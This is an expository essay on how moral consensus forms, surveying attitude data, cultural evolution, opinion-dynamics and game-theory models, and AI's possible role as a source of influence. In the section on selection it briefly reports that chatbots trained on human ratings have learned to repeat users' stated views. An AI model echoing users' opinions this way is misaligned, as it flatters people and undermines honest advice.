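# How moral consensus forms over time, and how human values may change alongside AI agents

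## What is being modelled, and what counts as evidence

Researchers who study moral change ask how a population comes to hold its moral opinions and why those opinions shift over decades. Social scientists track the shifts in surveys and texts, and theorists model the process behind them. With the arrival of large language models, which are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, researchers have also begun to ask what happens to moral opinion when people take advice from AI, or hand decisions to it, while the AI learns from them.

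Attitudes to homosexuality are among the best-documented cases. The World Values Survey and the European Values Survey have asked national samples since the 1980s whether homosexuality can be justified. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, pooled the answers and found that acceptance rose by about 0.65 log odds per decade (0.66 in an analysis of 50 societies fixed in advance, 0.64 with all 92 countries). The odds of an opinion are the number of people who hold it divided by the number who do not, and log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A rise of 0.65 per decade therefore means that the odds nearly doubled every ten years (e^0.65 ≈ 1.9).

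In percentages, one such decade raises a society's acceptance from 25 to 39 per cent, or from 90 to about 95. If this fast pace stayed constant, acceptance would still take nearly seventy years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, and almost forty more to reach 99.

The figure also depends on how answers were coded. Respondents used a ten-point scale, and Strimling and colleagues counted 7 to 10 as acceptance, counted 1 to 4 as rejection and dropped 5 and 6. If someone moves from 3 to 5, their answer is no longer counted as rejection, so the odds of acceptance rise even though the number of people counted as accepting hasn't changed.

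Several processes could produce the same rise in survey support for a moral view. People may have been persuaded by arguments or copied their friends, or older generations may have died and been replaced by younger ones with different views. Some people may only have become more willing to tell an interviewer what they already thought. These explanations lead to different forecasts, which is the reason for building models.

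### Values, norms and kinds of agreement

A value is a lasting view of what is good or important that guides many separate judgments. Someone who values fairness, for example, applies it to wages, marriage law and criminal sentencing. A moral norm is a shared rule about right and wrong conduct, which survey researchers measure as the average opinion in a society. Norms can change while values stay the same. In Strimling and colleagues' theory of norm change, the arguments people use about harm, fairness and liberty stay fixed for decades, and only their judgments of particular acts change. If they are right, a population can reverse its view of homosexuality without changing its values, and a survey question about a single act is only indirect evidence about values.

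Moral consensus is a state in which nearly everyone in a population holds the same position on a moral issue. In many mathematical models, though, consensus means that every simulated person ends up with exactly the same opinion, which no real population does. In politics, it often means a stable majority, such as 70 per cent of people holding the same view for thirty years. In most models, this would count as a failure to reach consensus, because a large minority continues to disagree.

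People can also agree on a rule for different reasons. One person opposes torture because God forbids it, another because it causes pain, and a third because it produces false confessions. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus when it concerns the principles of public life. A poll on torture can't distinguish it from agreement that extends to the reasons, because the poll records only people's answers. The difference would appear if someone proved that torture yields reliable confessions, since only the third person's opposition would weaken.

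### Variation, transmission and selection

Much of this research treats change in moral opinion as a case of cultural evolution, in which a population's beliefs and practices change through variation, transmission and selection. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that can affect behaviour and that people acquire from one another. Variation means that different versions of a belief or practice exist side by side. Transmission means that people learn them from one another, by observation or teaching. Selection means that some versions tend to gain more adopters than others.

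Unmarried cohabitation in Sweden, an example from Strimling and colleagues, fits the scheme well. In the mid-1800s, mainly in Stockholm, some couples began living together without marrying, perhaps because weddings had become more expensive. Their neighbours thought it scandalous. But others could see the arrangement and copy it, and enough did that living together for years before marriage, or without ever marrying, is now the Swedish norm. Chance also plays a part, through a process that students of cultural evolution call drift. For example, a custom can vanish from a small community because the few people who kept it up moved away.

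Selection works largely through learning biases, which are rules of thumb about whom and what to copy:

- Conformity bias favours the majority by more than its share. If 60 per cent hold a view, a conformist learner adopts it with a probability above 60 per cent.
- Prestige bias leads people to copy those whom others admire, even on matters that have nothing to do with the admiration.
- Payoff bias leads people to copy whoever is visibly doing well.
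- Content bias favours an idea for what is in it, because it is memorable, say, or disgusting, or persuasive.

The biases produce different patterns in the data. Conformity on its own makes minority opinions rarer, so it cannot explain how acceptance of homosexuality grew in places where most people rejected it. An opinion's content can help it grow from a minority view to a majority one. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites experiments in which people passed material along a chain and minority versions beat majority ones when they suited human cognition better. Content also matters in the theory of Strimling and colleagues, in which an opinion spreads because of the arguments that support it.

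*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) criticises the Darwinian frame, arguing that people rework ideas as they think them through, and that this purposeful change far outweighs any random change that occurs when ideas are passed on. On this view, a theory of selection would have to treat people as passive carriers of ready-made units. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) accepts that culture needs no faithful copying of discrete beliefs, and that intelligent agents often do the designing and selecting, but still finds all the conditions for evolution present. That seems a fair reply for culture in general, but the objection keeps some force for morality, because a person can reach a new position alone by noticing that two of their convictions conflict. Anyone using a model that contains only copying will attribute that change to social influence.

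### Lifetimes and generations

Average opinion can move because living people change their minds, or because people with one view die and people with another grow up. Suppose that each decade a sixth of all adults die and young people take their place, and that 80 per cent of the young people accept some practice, compared with 20 per cent of those who died. Acceptance then rises ten percentage points a decade without anyone changing their mind. If acceptance started at 30 per cent and grew at the pace seen for homosexuality, it would rise fifteen points in a decade. Even with such a wide generation gap, replacement would leave a third of that rise unexplained.

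Strimling and colleagues describe their theory as one of change within a generation. But the surveys draw a new sample in each wave, so researchers cannot use the pooled trend to distinguish people changing their minds from younger generations replacing older ones. They can separate the two better by grouping respondents by year of birth and following each cohort, and better still by interviewing the same people again. A diachronic model, one that follows a population through time, has to include at least one of these processes, and its forecasts depend on which it includes.

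ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so nobody who has had it since early childhood is old enough to answer an adult survey. Any effect AI has had on adult opinion so far must have come mostly through people changing their minds.

### Where AI enters

AI assistants already have a very large audience. OpenAI's products had more than one billion weekly users in September 2026, according to *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). By early November, the company's Adam Fry put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion users, which would be roughly one person in seven worldwide (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). Google reports more than one billion monthly users for its rival assistant, Gemini (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026). These figures can't be added together because many people use both assistants, and they measure how many people use them rather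 than how much they influence anyone's moral views.

Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "machine culture" for culture that machines mediate or generate, and they argue that AI changes variation, transmission and selection all at once. Their clearest case of new variation is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it calculated a human would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The quality of professional play had been nearly flat since 1950, but it rose abruptly after the match. Players copied AlphaGo's moves and also invented moves that neither humans nor AlphaGo had made before.

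Such discoveries can persist among people after the machines are gone. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes an experiment with 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight members. Half of the populations had three machines in the first generation and none afterwards. The machines changed how later, all-human generations solved the problem when the machines' strategies were ones that people rarely found but could easily learn. This result may not carry over to new moral arguments. People keep using a new Go move because it wins games, but moral positions have no agreed score, so people have no comparable test for telling a discovery from a persuasive mistake.

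The chatbot is the central example of transmission. People learn from it as they would from a teacher or a book. It reproduces what its training text contains, including the biases, and works poorly for communities with little written text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) treats this role as central to what the models are. It compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all condense what many people know into a form others can use, and lose detail in the process. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly consulting thousands of earlier applicants, and someone who asks whether to move an ageing parent into a care home is consulting a summary of what many people have written about duty and family. Cosma Shalizi, who co-wrote the paper, reserves the term "cultural technology"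 in a separate piece, written as CRS (2025), for things that change the process by which ideas pass between minds.

Farrell and colleagues expect such summaries to be more accurate about what is common in the training text than about what is rare. That could reduce value diversity, the spread of values within or between populations, even if no one's values change much. They also think designers could increase diversity instead, by building systems in which models with different perspectives debate one another.

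Their further claim, that it is a mistake to see large models as agents, is less convincing now. Friar reports that by August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. An AI agent acts on a person's behalf or takes part in social exchange, rather than only answering single questions. Unlike a library catalogue, it can negotiate or choose for its user. The comparison with print still explains where the moral content of such a system comes from. Guilbeault and colleagues reject the picture of AI as a humanlike mind but still treat it as a new actor in culture.

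Recommendation algorithms select what people see. They often favour morally charged material because platforms earn money from attention, and Brinkmann and colleagues note that this can make expressing outrage seem more appropriate. People also select how machines behave. Companies train chatbots on human ratings, and chatbots have learned to repeat their users' stated views. Together these make a feedback loop in which AI learns from people it has already influenced. One fear about such loops is value lock-in, in which a set of values or beliefs persists because the process that would revise it has weakened.

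### Explaining a consensus and justifying it

A model of how people came to agree does not show whether they are right. Strimling and colleagues base their theory on what they call argument advantage, which is how much better one side of an issue can be justified by harm, fairness and liberty than the other. They measured it by asking 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side. This measures which arguments people find applicable, not whether those arguments are sound, and the model would make the same predictions if they were unsound.

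A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can accept the theory and read the trend on homosexuality as a discovery, but she must also assume that arguments about harm and fairness tend to lead towards the moral facts. A constructivist thinks that moral truth is whatever people would agree on under the right conditions of reasoning, so he will ask whether people could hear both sides and whether anyone had the power to silence one of them. An anti-realist denies that there are moral facts, so she sees only attitudes converging, though she may welcome that because of her own values.

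The mechanism matters a lot to the first two. Agreement among a million people is some evidence for their view if each of them weighed the arguments. If most of them copied the majority, each copier adds almost no evidence, because they would have copied the opposite view just as readily. People who all take moral advice from one popular model may be closer to copying than they realize, however thoughtful each conversation is.

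### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory shows what follows from assumptions. Much of it belongs to opinion dynamics, which models how people influence one another's opinions. Where the equations are too hard to solve, researchers use agent-based models, which simulate many individuals following simple rules to see how the population behaves. Both methods can prove that a mechanism is enough to produce agreement, but not that it produced any agreement in history, because rival mechanisms often give the same curve of agreement over time.

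Surveys record what real people told interviewers, over decades and across most of the world. They have no control group, and for some questions in some countries there are only two points in time. Texts give a longer and denser record, but AI now complicates it. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that language models both reflect a culture and change it, so as the models get better at measuring where the culture is, they get worse at forecasting where it is going. They liken this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which is a loose comparison because they don't supply an exact bound as physics does. The problem is real in practice, because text from 2026 mixes human and machine writing, and a shift in moral vocabulary could come from either. *Technohybridism* (2026), a work on language change, treats separating machine-caused change from ordinary change as a problem in its own right.

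Logs of AI use record what people ask and what answers they get, but not what anyone believes a month later. Simulated societies of language-model agents let a researcher rerun history with one thing changed, which is impossible with a real society, but the results are primarily about the agents. Guilbeault and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether such agents reproduce human thinking step by step, and defend them only as a guide to aggregate patterns.

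Experiments on people are the best evidence of cause, because chance decides who talks to the AI, but they are short. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the link between short experiments and long-run change among the field's open questions. Attitudes to homosexuality illustrate the gap. A rise of 0.65 log odds per decade is 0.065 a year, or about 1.6 percentage points in an evenly divided population. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment with a yes-or-no question would need around 15,000 people in each group to detect a shift that small. An effect big enough to detect in an ordinary experiment would be huge by historical standards if it lasted and spread, but a single session cannot show whether it does.

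## Models of social influence and the conditions for agreement

Opinion dynamics studies where a population's opinions end up after many conversations, in each of which one person hears what another thinks and moves some way towards it. In the early models, the population nearly always ended up in agreement. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) quotes the psychologist Robert Abelson, who wondered in 1964 "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" that researchers kept finding in divided communities. Much of the later theory identifies assumptions that produce this outcome.

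### Repeated averaging

In the simplest model, an opinion is a number between 0 and 1, such as how acceptable a person finds some practice. Everyone gives fixed weights to their own opinion and to other people's, and each person's weights add up to one. In every round, everyone moves to their weighted average:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight i gives to j's opinion. The rule comes from *Reaching a Consensus* (DeGroot, 1974), which describes how a committee could pool its members' probability estimates.

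Suppose Anna gives weight 0.8 to her own opinion and 0.2 to Ben's, while Ben gives 0.4 to Anna's and 0.6 to his own. Anna starts at 0 (the practice is never acceptable) and Ben at 1 (it always is). After one round they are at 0.2 and 0.6, after two at 0.28 and 0.44, and after three at 0.312 and 0.376. The gap shrinks to 40 per cent of its previous size each round, and both approach 1/3. This is nearer to Anna's starting point because Ben gives her opinion twice the weight that she gives his, so her starting opinion counts for two thirds of the result and his for one third.

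Larger groups work the same way. Wolitzky (2022) shows in *Lecture 5* of an MIT course on networks that each person's share in the final consensus depends only on the weights, not on anyone's initial opinion. People have a large share if others listen to them, especially if those others are influential too.

Consensus is certain if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through intermediaries, and opinions don't cycle. If a woman listens only to her two friends and they listen only to her, for example, the two sides swap opinions forever. In a connected group, this can't happen if even one person gives some weight to their own opinion. *The Projection Method for Reaching Consensus and the Regularized Power Limit* (Agaev and Chebotarev, 2011) starts from a weaker condition, well known in the field, that at least one person's influence must reach the whole group. This condition fails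 when two groups each listen only to their own members, and each group then settles on its own opinion.

Such a consensus need not be accurate, even on questions that have a right answer. Wolitzky considers a group whose members start with independent, unbiased estimates of some truth. As the group grows, its consensus approaches the truth only if every person's influence shrinks towards zero. A moral realist who wants to treat agreement as evidence would therefore need to know how concentrated influence was.

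### How connections set the speed

A guarantee of eventual consensus is of little use if reaching it takes a thousand years. If two communities each agree internally, and everyone gives 99 per cent of their weight to their own community's view and 1 per cent to the other's, the gap between the communities shrinks by 2 per cent each round and takes about 34 rounds to halve. If the outside weight is 10 per cent, the gap halves in about three rounds.

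The shape of the network also affects how quickly people agree. If ten people stand in a circle and each repeatedly averages their own opinion equally with those of their two neighbours, the differences that fade most slowly, those between opposite sides of the circle, halve about every five rounds. In a circle of a hundred people, halving these differences takes about 527 rounds, because opinions have to pass through everyone in between to reach the other side. If all hundred gave equal weight to everyone's opinion, including their own, they would agree after one round.

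Algebraic connectivity measures how well connected a network is, and is computed from a matrix that records who is linked to whom. It is zero if the network falls into separate pieces, and small if only a few links join large parts of it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, note that the speed of convergence depends on it. Towns and countries with few links between them can therefore reach local agreement quickly but keep disagreeing with one another for a very long time, even though nobody in the model is stubborn.

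### A source that never updates

The model can also include a source that influences people but whose own opinion stays fixed. If someone gives the source a weight of 0.01 per round and keeps 0.99 for their own opinion, 99 per cent of the gap between the two opinions remains after one round and 0.99 × 0.99 of it after two. Half the gap is gone after about 69 rounds, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5, and nine tenths after about 229.

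Two people who listen to each other can still be drawn all the way to a fixed source. Suppose Anna and Ben each give a weight of 0.01 to a source whose opinion is fixed at 1, and divide the remaining 0.99 between themselves in the same proportions as before. Within about five rounds they nearly agree, at a little above 1/3, and their disagreement appears settled. Their opinions then keep drifting towards 1, passing 2/3 after about 69 rounds. The source alone determines the final consensus, whatever Anna and Ben first thought. A smaller positive weight on the source would only delay this. If only Anna listens to the source, her influence still draws Ben to 1, and their remaining distance from it halves about every 104 rounds.

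Hegselmann and Krause show that listening less and less protects people from fully adopting someone else's fixed opinion only if their openness falls quickly enough. In their example, one person never updates, and from round 2 onwards the other gives that person's opinion less weight each round. If the weight in round t is 1/t (a half, a third, a quarter and so on), the listener still converges completely on the fixed opinion, because the weights add up to infinity. If it is 1/t² (a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on), the weights have a finite sum and the listener moves only halfway towards the fixed opinion.

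A sacred text or a founding constitution is close to a fixed source of influence, although its readers reinterpret it. Real societies usually have several such sources. If two of them express different positions and each has its own followers, full consensus is impossible. By contrast, Tomašev and colleagues model an AI assistant that learns from its user as an anchor whose own position changes.

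### Attachment to a first opinion

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, kept the averaging but allowed whatever had shaped a person's first opinion to go on acting in every later round. In the notation of Hegselmann and Krause, each person has a degree of attachment gᵢ between 0 and 1, and the rule becomes:

xᵢ(t + 1) = gᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

In the original paper, attachment is broader than stubbornness and reflects outside conditions, including the characteristics of individuals and groups. A cattle farmer may be open to arguments about eating meat and still drift back to her original view after every conversation, because she makes her living from cattle.

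If Anna and Ben each keep half of their initial opinion, they move to 0.1 and 0.8 in the first round and 0.12 and 0.76 in the second, and eventually settle at 0.125 and 0.75. More conversation doesn't change these opinions. Anna's weighted average of the two is 0.25, and the midpoint between that and her initial 0 is 0.125, which is already her opinion.

If they have equal attachment g, the gap between them ends at g / (1 − 0.4(1 − g)). That is 0.625 when g is 0.5, 0.16 when g is 0.1, and less than 0.02 when g is 0.01. Any attachment rules out exact agreement, but a population with weak attachments could still come close enough for nearly everyone to fall on the same side in a survey.

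Hegselmann and Krause state that, given enough influence between people, a group reaches consensus only if everyone with some attachment to their initial opinion agreed at the start. If only one person has such an attachment, the whole group ends up at that person's initial opinion. They illustrate lasting disagreement with a group of four from Friedkin and Johnsen's later work. The members start at 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the third ignores everyone else. Under plain averaging, all four would end at 75. With attachment, they end at about 60, 60, 75 and 75, so the third member moves the others much closer to 75 without bringing the whole group to agreement.

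The tiny weight in the previous section therefore has a large effect only if people have no lasting attachment to their first opinions. Someone who gives a weight of 0.01 to a fixed source and 0.01 to their first opinion in each round ends up midway between the two. Later theorists have let the network change over time, and *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) again treats such attachments as a reason groups may fail to agree.

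Friedkin and Johnsen addressed a long-running dispute between sociologists who studied conformity and those who studied conflict. They argued that a single theory of influence could explain both. The same process pulls a lone dissenter towards a united group and leaves a varied group divided, depending on how far apart people's initial views are and who influences whom.

### Listening only to people who are close enough

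People may also stop listening to anyone whose views are too distant from their own. In Deffuant, Neau and colleagues' *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), two people meet at random and compare opinions x and x′. Each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other, so x becomes x + μ(x′ − x), but only if their opinions differ by less than a threshold d. Deffuant and colleagues suggest that people whose views differ more than this may not discuss an issue because of misunderstanding, conflicting interests or social pressure.

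In Hegselmann and Krause's version, everyone moves at the same time to the plain average of all opinions within a fixed distance, or reach, of their own. They ran it on 625 random opinions between 0 and 1. With a reach of 0.01, 38 different opinions remained. A reach of 0.15 left two camps, and a reach of 0.25 produced consensus. These were single runs, but fifty repetitions at each of forty settings showed the same pattern.

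The two camps are surprising because a chain of close opinions connects everybody at the start. In a small example, six people start at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each listens to anyone no more than 1 away. The people at the ends have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards. They bunch up with the people next to them, and these bunches pull the middle two apart. After five rounds the middle two, who started at 2 and 3, are at about 1.89 and 3.11, too far apart to listen to each other. The group then settles permanently into camps at about 1.67 and 3.33, even though nobody became more extreme or less willing to listen.

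For the pairwise version, *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* (Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, 2001) reports a single cluster when the threshold d was above 0.3. Below that, the number of clusters was roughly 1/(2d), rounded down, which gives two at a threshold of 0.2 and five at 0.1. A few tolerant people can reunite the rest. In a simulation with 192 people whose threshold was 0.2 and eight whose threshold was 0.4, two clusters formed at first, but the eight kept talking to both, and the clusters merged after about 12,000 meetings. This effect is less dependable if people grow surer of themselves as they talk. When thresholds shrank with experience, populations that would otherwise have agreed ended up in several clusters, with many stragglers outside them.

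### Cultures made of many traits

Each of these models follows one opinion at a time, but people also choose whom to talk to by what else they have in common. *The Dissemination of Culture* (Axelrod, 1997) represents a person's culture as a list of features, such as religion or dress, each with one of several possible traits. People have fixed places on a map. At each step, someone interacts with a neighbour with a probability equal to the share of features on which they match, and then copies one of the traits on which they differ. Neighbours who match on three features out of five have a 60 per cent chance of interacting, and match on four if they do, while neighbours who match on none never interact.

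In Axelrod's model, change stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or has nothing in common. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* proves that the model always reaches such a state, and that the starting conditions determine the probability of each possible final state. The final state may be a single culture or several regions that have nothing in common with the regions next to them, even though each interaction made two people more alike.

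Axelrod's simulations ended with fewer regions when culture had more features and more regions when each feature had more possible traits. This is because both numbers affect how likely neighbours are to have something in common. If traits are random, two neighbours with five features and ten possible traits for each have nothing in common 59 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for fifteen features. Regions also became fewer when people could interact over longer distances and, to Axelrod's surprise, when the territory grew beyond a certain size.

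His regions are fragile, because occasional random changes in traits can give separated neighbours something in common again. *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011) reports that diversity is much more robust when people respond to several neighbours together rather than one at a time, while still preferring those who resemble them. A lone innovator then conforms to the surrounding majority before the new trait can connect separate groups. On this account, cultures stay different from one another by discouraging innovation among their own members, which is uncomfortable for anyone who values both moral diversity and the freedom to dissent.

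Deffuant and colleagues built a similar model in which each person had a list of yes-or-no opinions and would tolerate only a limited number of disagreements. The groups that formed had unrelated lists rather than opposite ones. This seems unlike politics in many countries, where someone's view on abortion helps predict their view on immigration.

### What is missing for morality

If the labels on the scale are swapped, so that 0 means full acceptance and 1 means full rejection, every basic model here gives the mirror image of its earlier result. The equations do not favour abolishing slavery over bringing it back, because they leave out the content of an opinion, the reasons for or against it, and what people gain or lose by holding it.

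This makes it hard to explain how a minority view becomes nearly universal. Averaging never takes anyone outside the range of the starting opinions, and a larger group has more effect only through its members' combined weight. If a tenth of a population fully accepts a practice (1), the rest fully reject it (0) and all have equal influence, they eventually agree on 0.1. To bring the consensus to 0.9, the original accepters would need nine tenths of all the influence. Hegselmann and Krause produce a drift in one direction by letting everyone consider more distant opinions on one side than on the other, but they assume this asymmetry without explaining it. A theory of moral change has to explain it, for example by the payoffs of following a norm or the arguments that support it.

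Representing opinions as points on a numerical scale is a strong assumption. Two people who disagree about the time limit for legal abortion can settle on a number of weeks in between, but it is much less clear what opinion lies a third of the way from "God forbids this" to "there is no God".

*Moral foundations in an interacting neural networks society* (Vicente, Susemihl and colleagues, 2013) gives opinions more structure. It draws on moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, which holds that people judge moral issues along at least five dimensions: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each simulated person is a very small neural network with five adjustable weights, one for each dimension. A person's opinion depends on how closely those weights line up with the average issue under debate in the society. Disagreeing with neighbours causes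 psychological discomfort, and people adjust their weights to reduce it. A parameter δ sets how much they learn from neighbours who already agree with them. At δ = 0 they learn only from disagreement, and at δ = 1 they learn equally from agreement and disagreement.

Vicente and colleagues compared the model with questionnaires from 14,250 people who had also stated their politics. For each political group, they looked for the δ whose simulated spread of opinions best matched the group's real spread. The best-matching δ rose from the very liberal to the conservative, and groups with a higher δ had less diverse opinions. When they changed the issues under debate in the simulation, they found that populations with the δ of liberals adapted fastest. They had not fitted the model to produce this result, which counts in its favour, but they had no data on how fast real liberals and conservatives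 adapt.

The model has less moral content than the names of its dimensions suggest. Vicente and colleagues say that it has no semantics, so swapping purity and harm would change nothing. To compare the model with the data, they also used conservatives' average answer to represent the issues under debate. This choice alone places conservatives closer to that standard than liberals.

Navarre, Pedersen and Moore (2025), in *Political Polarization and Fractionalisation from Rational Values-Based Inference*, used the same five dimensions to model people who signal their values to one another. They gave each simulated person the answers of a real respondent, drawn from 20,057 Americans, with about as many liberals as conservatives. In each step, everyone shows which of two randomly selected values, such as loyalty and fairness, matters more to them. The others use this signal to update their estimate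 of that person's values, and shift their own values most towards those of people who seem similar to them.

They expected the process to help explain polarization, but in 50 simulations of about 100 people each, run for 1,500 steps, liberals and conservatives converged on the same moderate values. An earlier model by Pedersen and Moore, based on the same theory, had produced echo chambers and moral convergence among liberals only. The convergence in the 50 simulations also differs from reality, where liberals and conservatives still form distinct groups.

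A comparison with the older models suggests why. In the 2025 version, everyone observes everyone else, and influence weakens as people differ more but never reaches zero, so the network stays connected, as in DeGroot's model. In bounded-confidence models, camps form because people who differ too much have no influence on each other. Navarre and colleagues give the lack of a distinction between in-group and out-group as a possible cause. They also suspect an artefact, because people in the model learn from their own signals, and the random choice of which two values to compare may push those signals towards the middle.

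### Fitting the models to real opinions

In 1990, Friedkin and Johnsen knew of no research programme that had tested their model's implications. By 2002, Hegselmann and Krause reported that researchers had used the model to estimate from experiments how susceptible people are to one another. This is feasible in a small group, where an experimenter can record everyone's first opinion and ask who influenced whom. But a model of a society of just 1,000 people has nearly a million weights for how much each person influences each other person, and opinion surveys do not measure any of them.

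Simplifying the weights also causes problems. Much applied research assumes that all of a person's friends have equal influence, then tests whether the friends' average opinion predicts the person's own. Friedkin and Johnsen warn that a successful prediction doesn't show that the group has a norm. It may not show influence either, since people tend to choose friends who already agree with them. In the model used by Vicente and colleagues, the fit depends on the number of neighbours multiplied by the pressure from each, so opinion data alone cannot distinguish a few persuasive neighbours from many less persuasive ones. When they moved the model to a real Facebook network of 6,596 users, who had four times as many neighbours on average, they got a similar match by cutting the pressure from each to a quarter.

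A single survey that finds two camps fits almost all of these models. The camps may be slowly averaging their opinions through a few links, their members may be attached to their first opinions, or they may have stopped listening to each other. Repeated interviews with the same people, combined with an experiment that puts them in contact, could distinguish these cases. If the camps are slowly averaging, the gap should keep narrowing, and more contact should speed this up. If people are attached to their first opinions, contact should shift their views to a new stable point, and the views should move back when contact ends. If they have stopped listening, contact between the camps should have no effect until someone with intermediate views joins.

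The shape of a long trend also helps distinguish between models of influence. If a fixed source influences everyone equally, average acceptance rises fastest at the beginning, and the yearly gain falls by nearly half as acceptance grows from 10 to 50 per cent. If acceptance instead rises at a steady pace in log odds, the yearly gain almost triples over the same range. This second pattern would rule out the simplest fixed source, but not a fixed source whose audience grows as its listeners recruit others.

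## Models in which moral norms spread because they pay

Evolutionary game theory starts from what people gain or lose by following a norm, which the influence models leave out. Each person in a population follows a strategy, such as keeping promises or breaking them when that benefits them, and gets a payoff that depends on the strategies of the people they meet. More people then adopt the strategies with high payoffs.

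The most common rule for this growth is the replicator dynamics. A strategy's share of the population, p, changes in each generation according to its own payoff W and the population's average payoff W̄:

p(t + 1) = p(t) × W / W̄

A strategy with a payoff 10 per cent above average therefore grows by 10 per cent. Biologists developed the rule to describe inheritance, but it also fits learning by imitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the same dynamics arise if each person compares their payoff with that of someone picked at random and, if the other person did better, switches to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. A generation in the model can then represent a round of copying among living people.

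### Why a better norm may fail to spread

*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) uses Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only by working together, although each could catch a hare alone. A deer hunter gets 4 if their partner also hunts deer and 0 if not, while a hare hunter always gets 3. If a share p of the population hunts deer, a deer hunter gets 4p on average, which is more than 3 only when p is above 75 per cent. Refusing to pay bribes can have the same structure. It works well where nearly everyone refuses, but someone who refuses alone doesn't get a permit.

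Under the replicator dynamics, the share of cooperators in a population rises above 99 per cent after 18 generations if it starts at 80 per cent, but falls below 1 per cent after ten if it starts at 70 per cent. Everyone would be better off in the first population, but no one in the second has a reason to switch alone.

Random experimentation doesn't solve this. If everyone is hunting hare, the safe option, more than three quarters of the population must try cooperating at once to escape, whereas slightly more than a quarter trying the safe option is enough to destroy universal cooperation. If such experiments are rare, the population spends almost all its time playing safe. Skyrms cites work by the economist Glenn Ellison in which people arranged in a circle play only with their neighbours. They are just as likely to end up playing safe, and they get there much faster.

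Repeated meetings help cooperation somewhat. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. In Skyrms's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat, while a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Suppose that after each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another with the same partner. Two conditional cooperators, who cooperate until someone cheats them, can then expect a total of 7.5 each, while a constant cheat who meets one of them can expect 7. Two constant cheats can expect 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets a cheat can expect 4. Conditional cooperation therefore does better than constant cheating if more than two thirds of the population practise it, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into another stag hunt.

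Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle found a better way out by letting the people in their model learn whom to meet. The more a person gains from a meeting, the more likely they are to return to that partner, so deer hunters find one another. If people adjust their partners quickly and only occasionally copy the most successful person in the group, everyone ends up hunting deer. If they instead choose the best reply to what their last partner did, the group splits permanently into deer hunters and hare hunters, and the two groups never meet.

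### Fair shares

In the simplest bargaining game, two people with equal claims can divide ten coins. Each makes a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Alexander and Skyrms (1999) note in *Bargaining with Neighbors* that people who play this game in experiments split equally. Rational self-interest alone can't explain that, because whenever two demands add up to ten, neither player could do better by changing only their own.

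Skyrms had earlier simulated the game with the replicator dynamics and random starting populations, and about 62 per cent of the populations ended with everyone demanding half. Alexander and Skyrms repeated the simulation 100,000 times, and 62,209 runs ended in equal division. In 27,469 runs the population settled into a mixture of people who demanded four coins and people who demanded six, in 8,801 into a mixture of three and seven, and in the remaining 1,521 into a more unequal outcome.

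The four-six mixture is stable when two thirds of people demand four. Those who demand four always get it, and those who demand six succeed two thirds of the time, so both groups average four. A newcomer who demands five also succeeds two thirds of the time but averages only 3.3, so the fair demand dies out. Alexander and Skyrms calculate that in a population of 10,000, 1,334 of the people demanding six would have to switch to five at once to break the pattern.

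Fairness does much better if people tend to meet others who behave as they do. Suppose a fraction ε of each person's meetings are with their own type and the rest are random. People who demand five gain from meeting each other, while people who demand six get nothing when they meet. Once ε exceeds about 0.13, a few people who demand five can invade the four-six mixture, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that at 0.2 equal division is practically certain.

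Interacting with neighbours can create this correlation. Alexander and Skyrms simulated 10,000 people on a square grid, where each person played with the eight nearest and then copied the most successful of them. More than 99.5 per cent of trials ended in equal division, after about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 when people met at random. To check whether the copying rule was responsible, they also ran trials that gave people new random "neighbours" each generation. Of these, 6,833 out of 10,000 ended in equal division, compared with 9,972 with fixed neighbours.

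The difference arises at the border between fair and unequal regions. Someone at the border who demands six can succeed with at most five of their eight neighbours, because the other three demand five. Their total is therefore at most 30. A fair player facing that person succeeds with seven of eight neighbours, for a total of 35. People near the border therefore copy the fair player, and the fair region grows.

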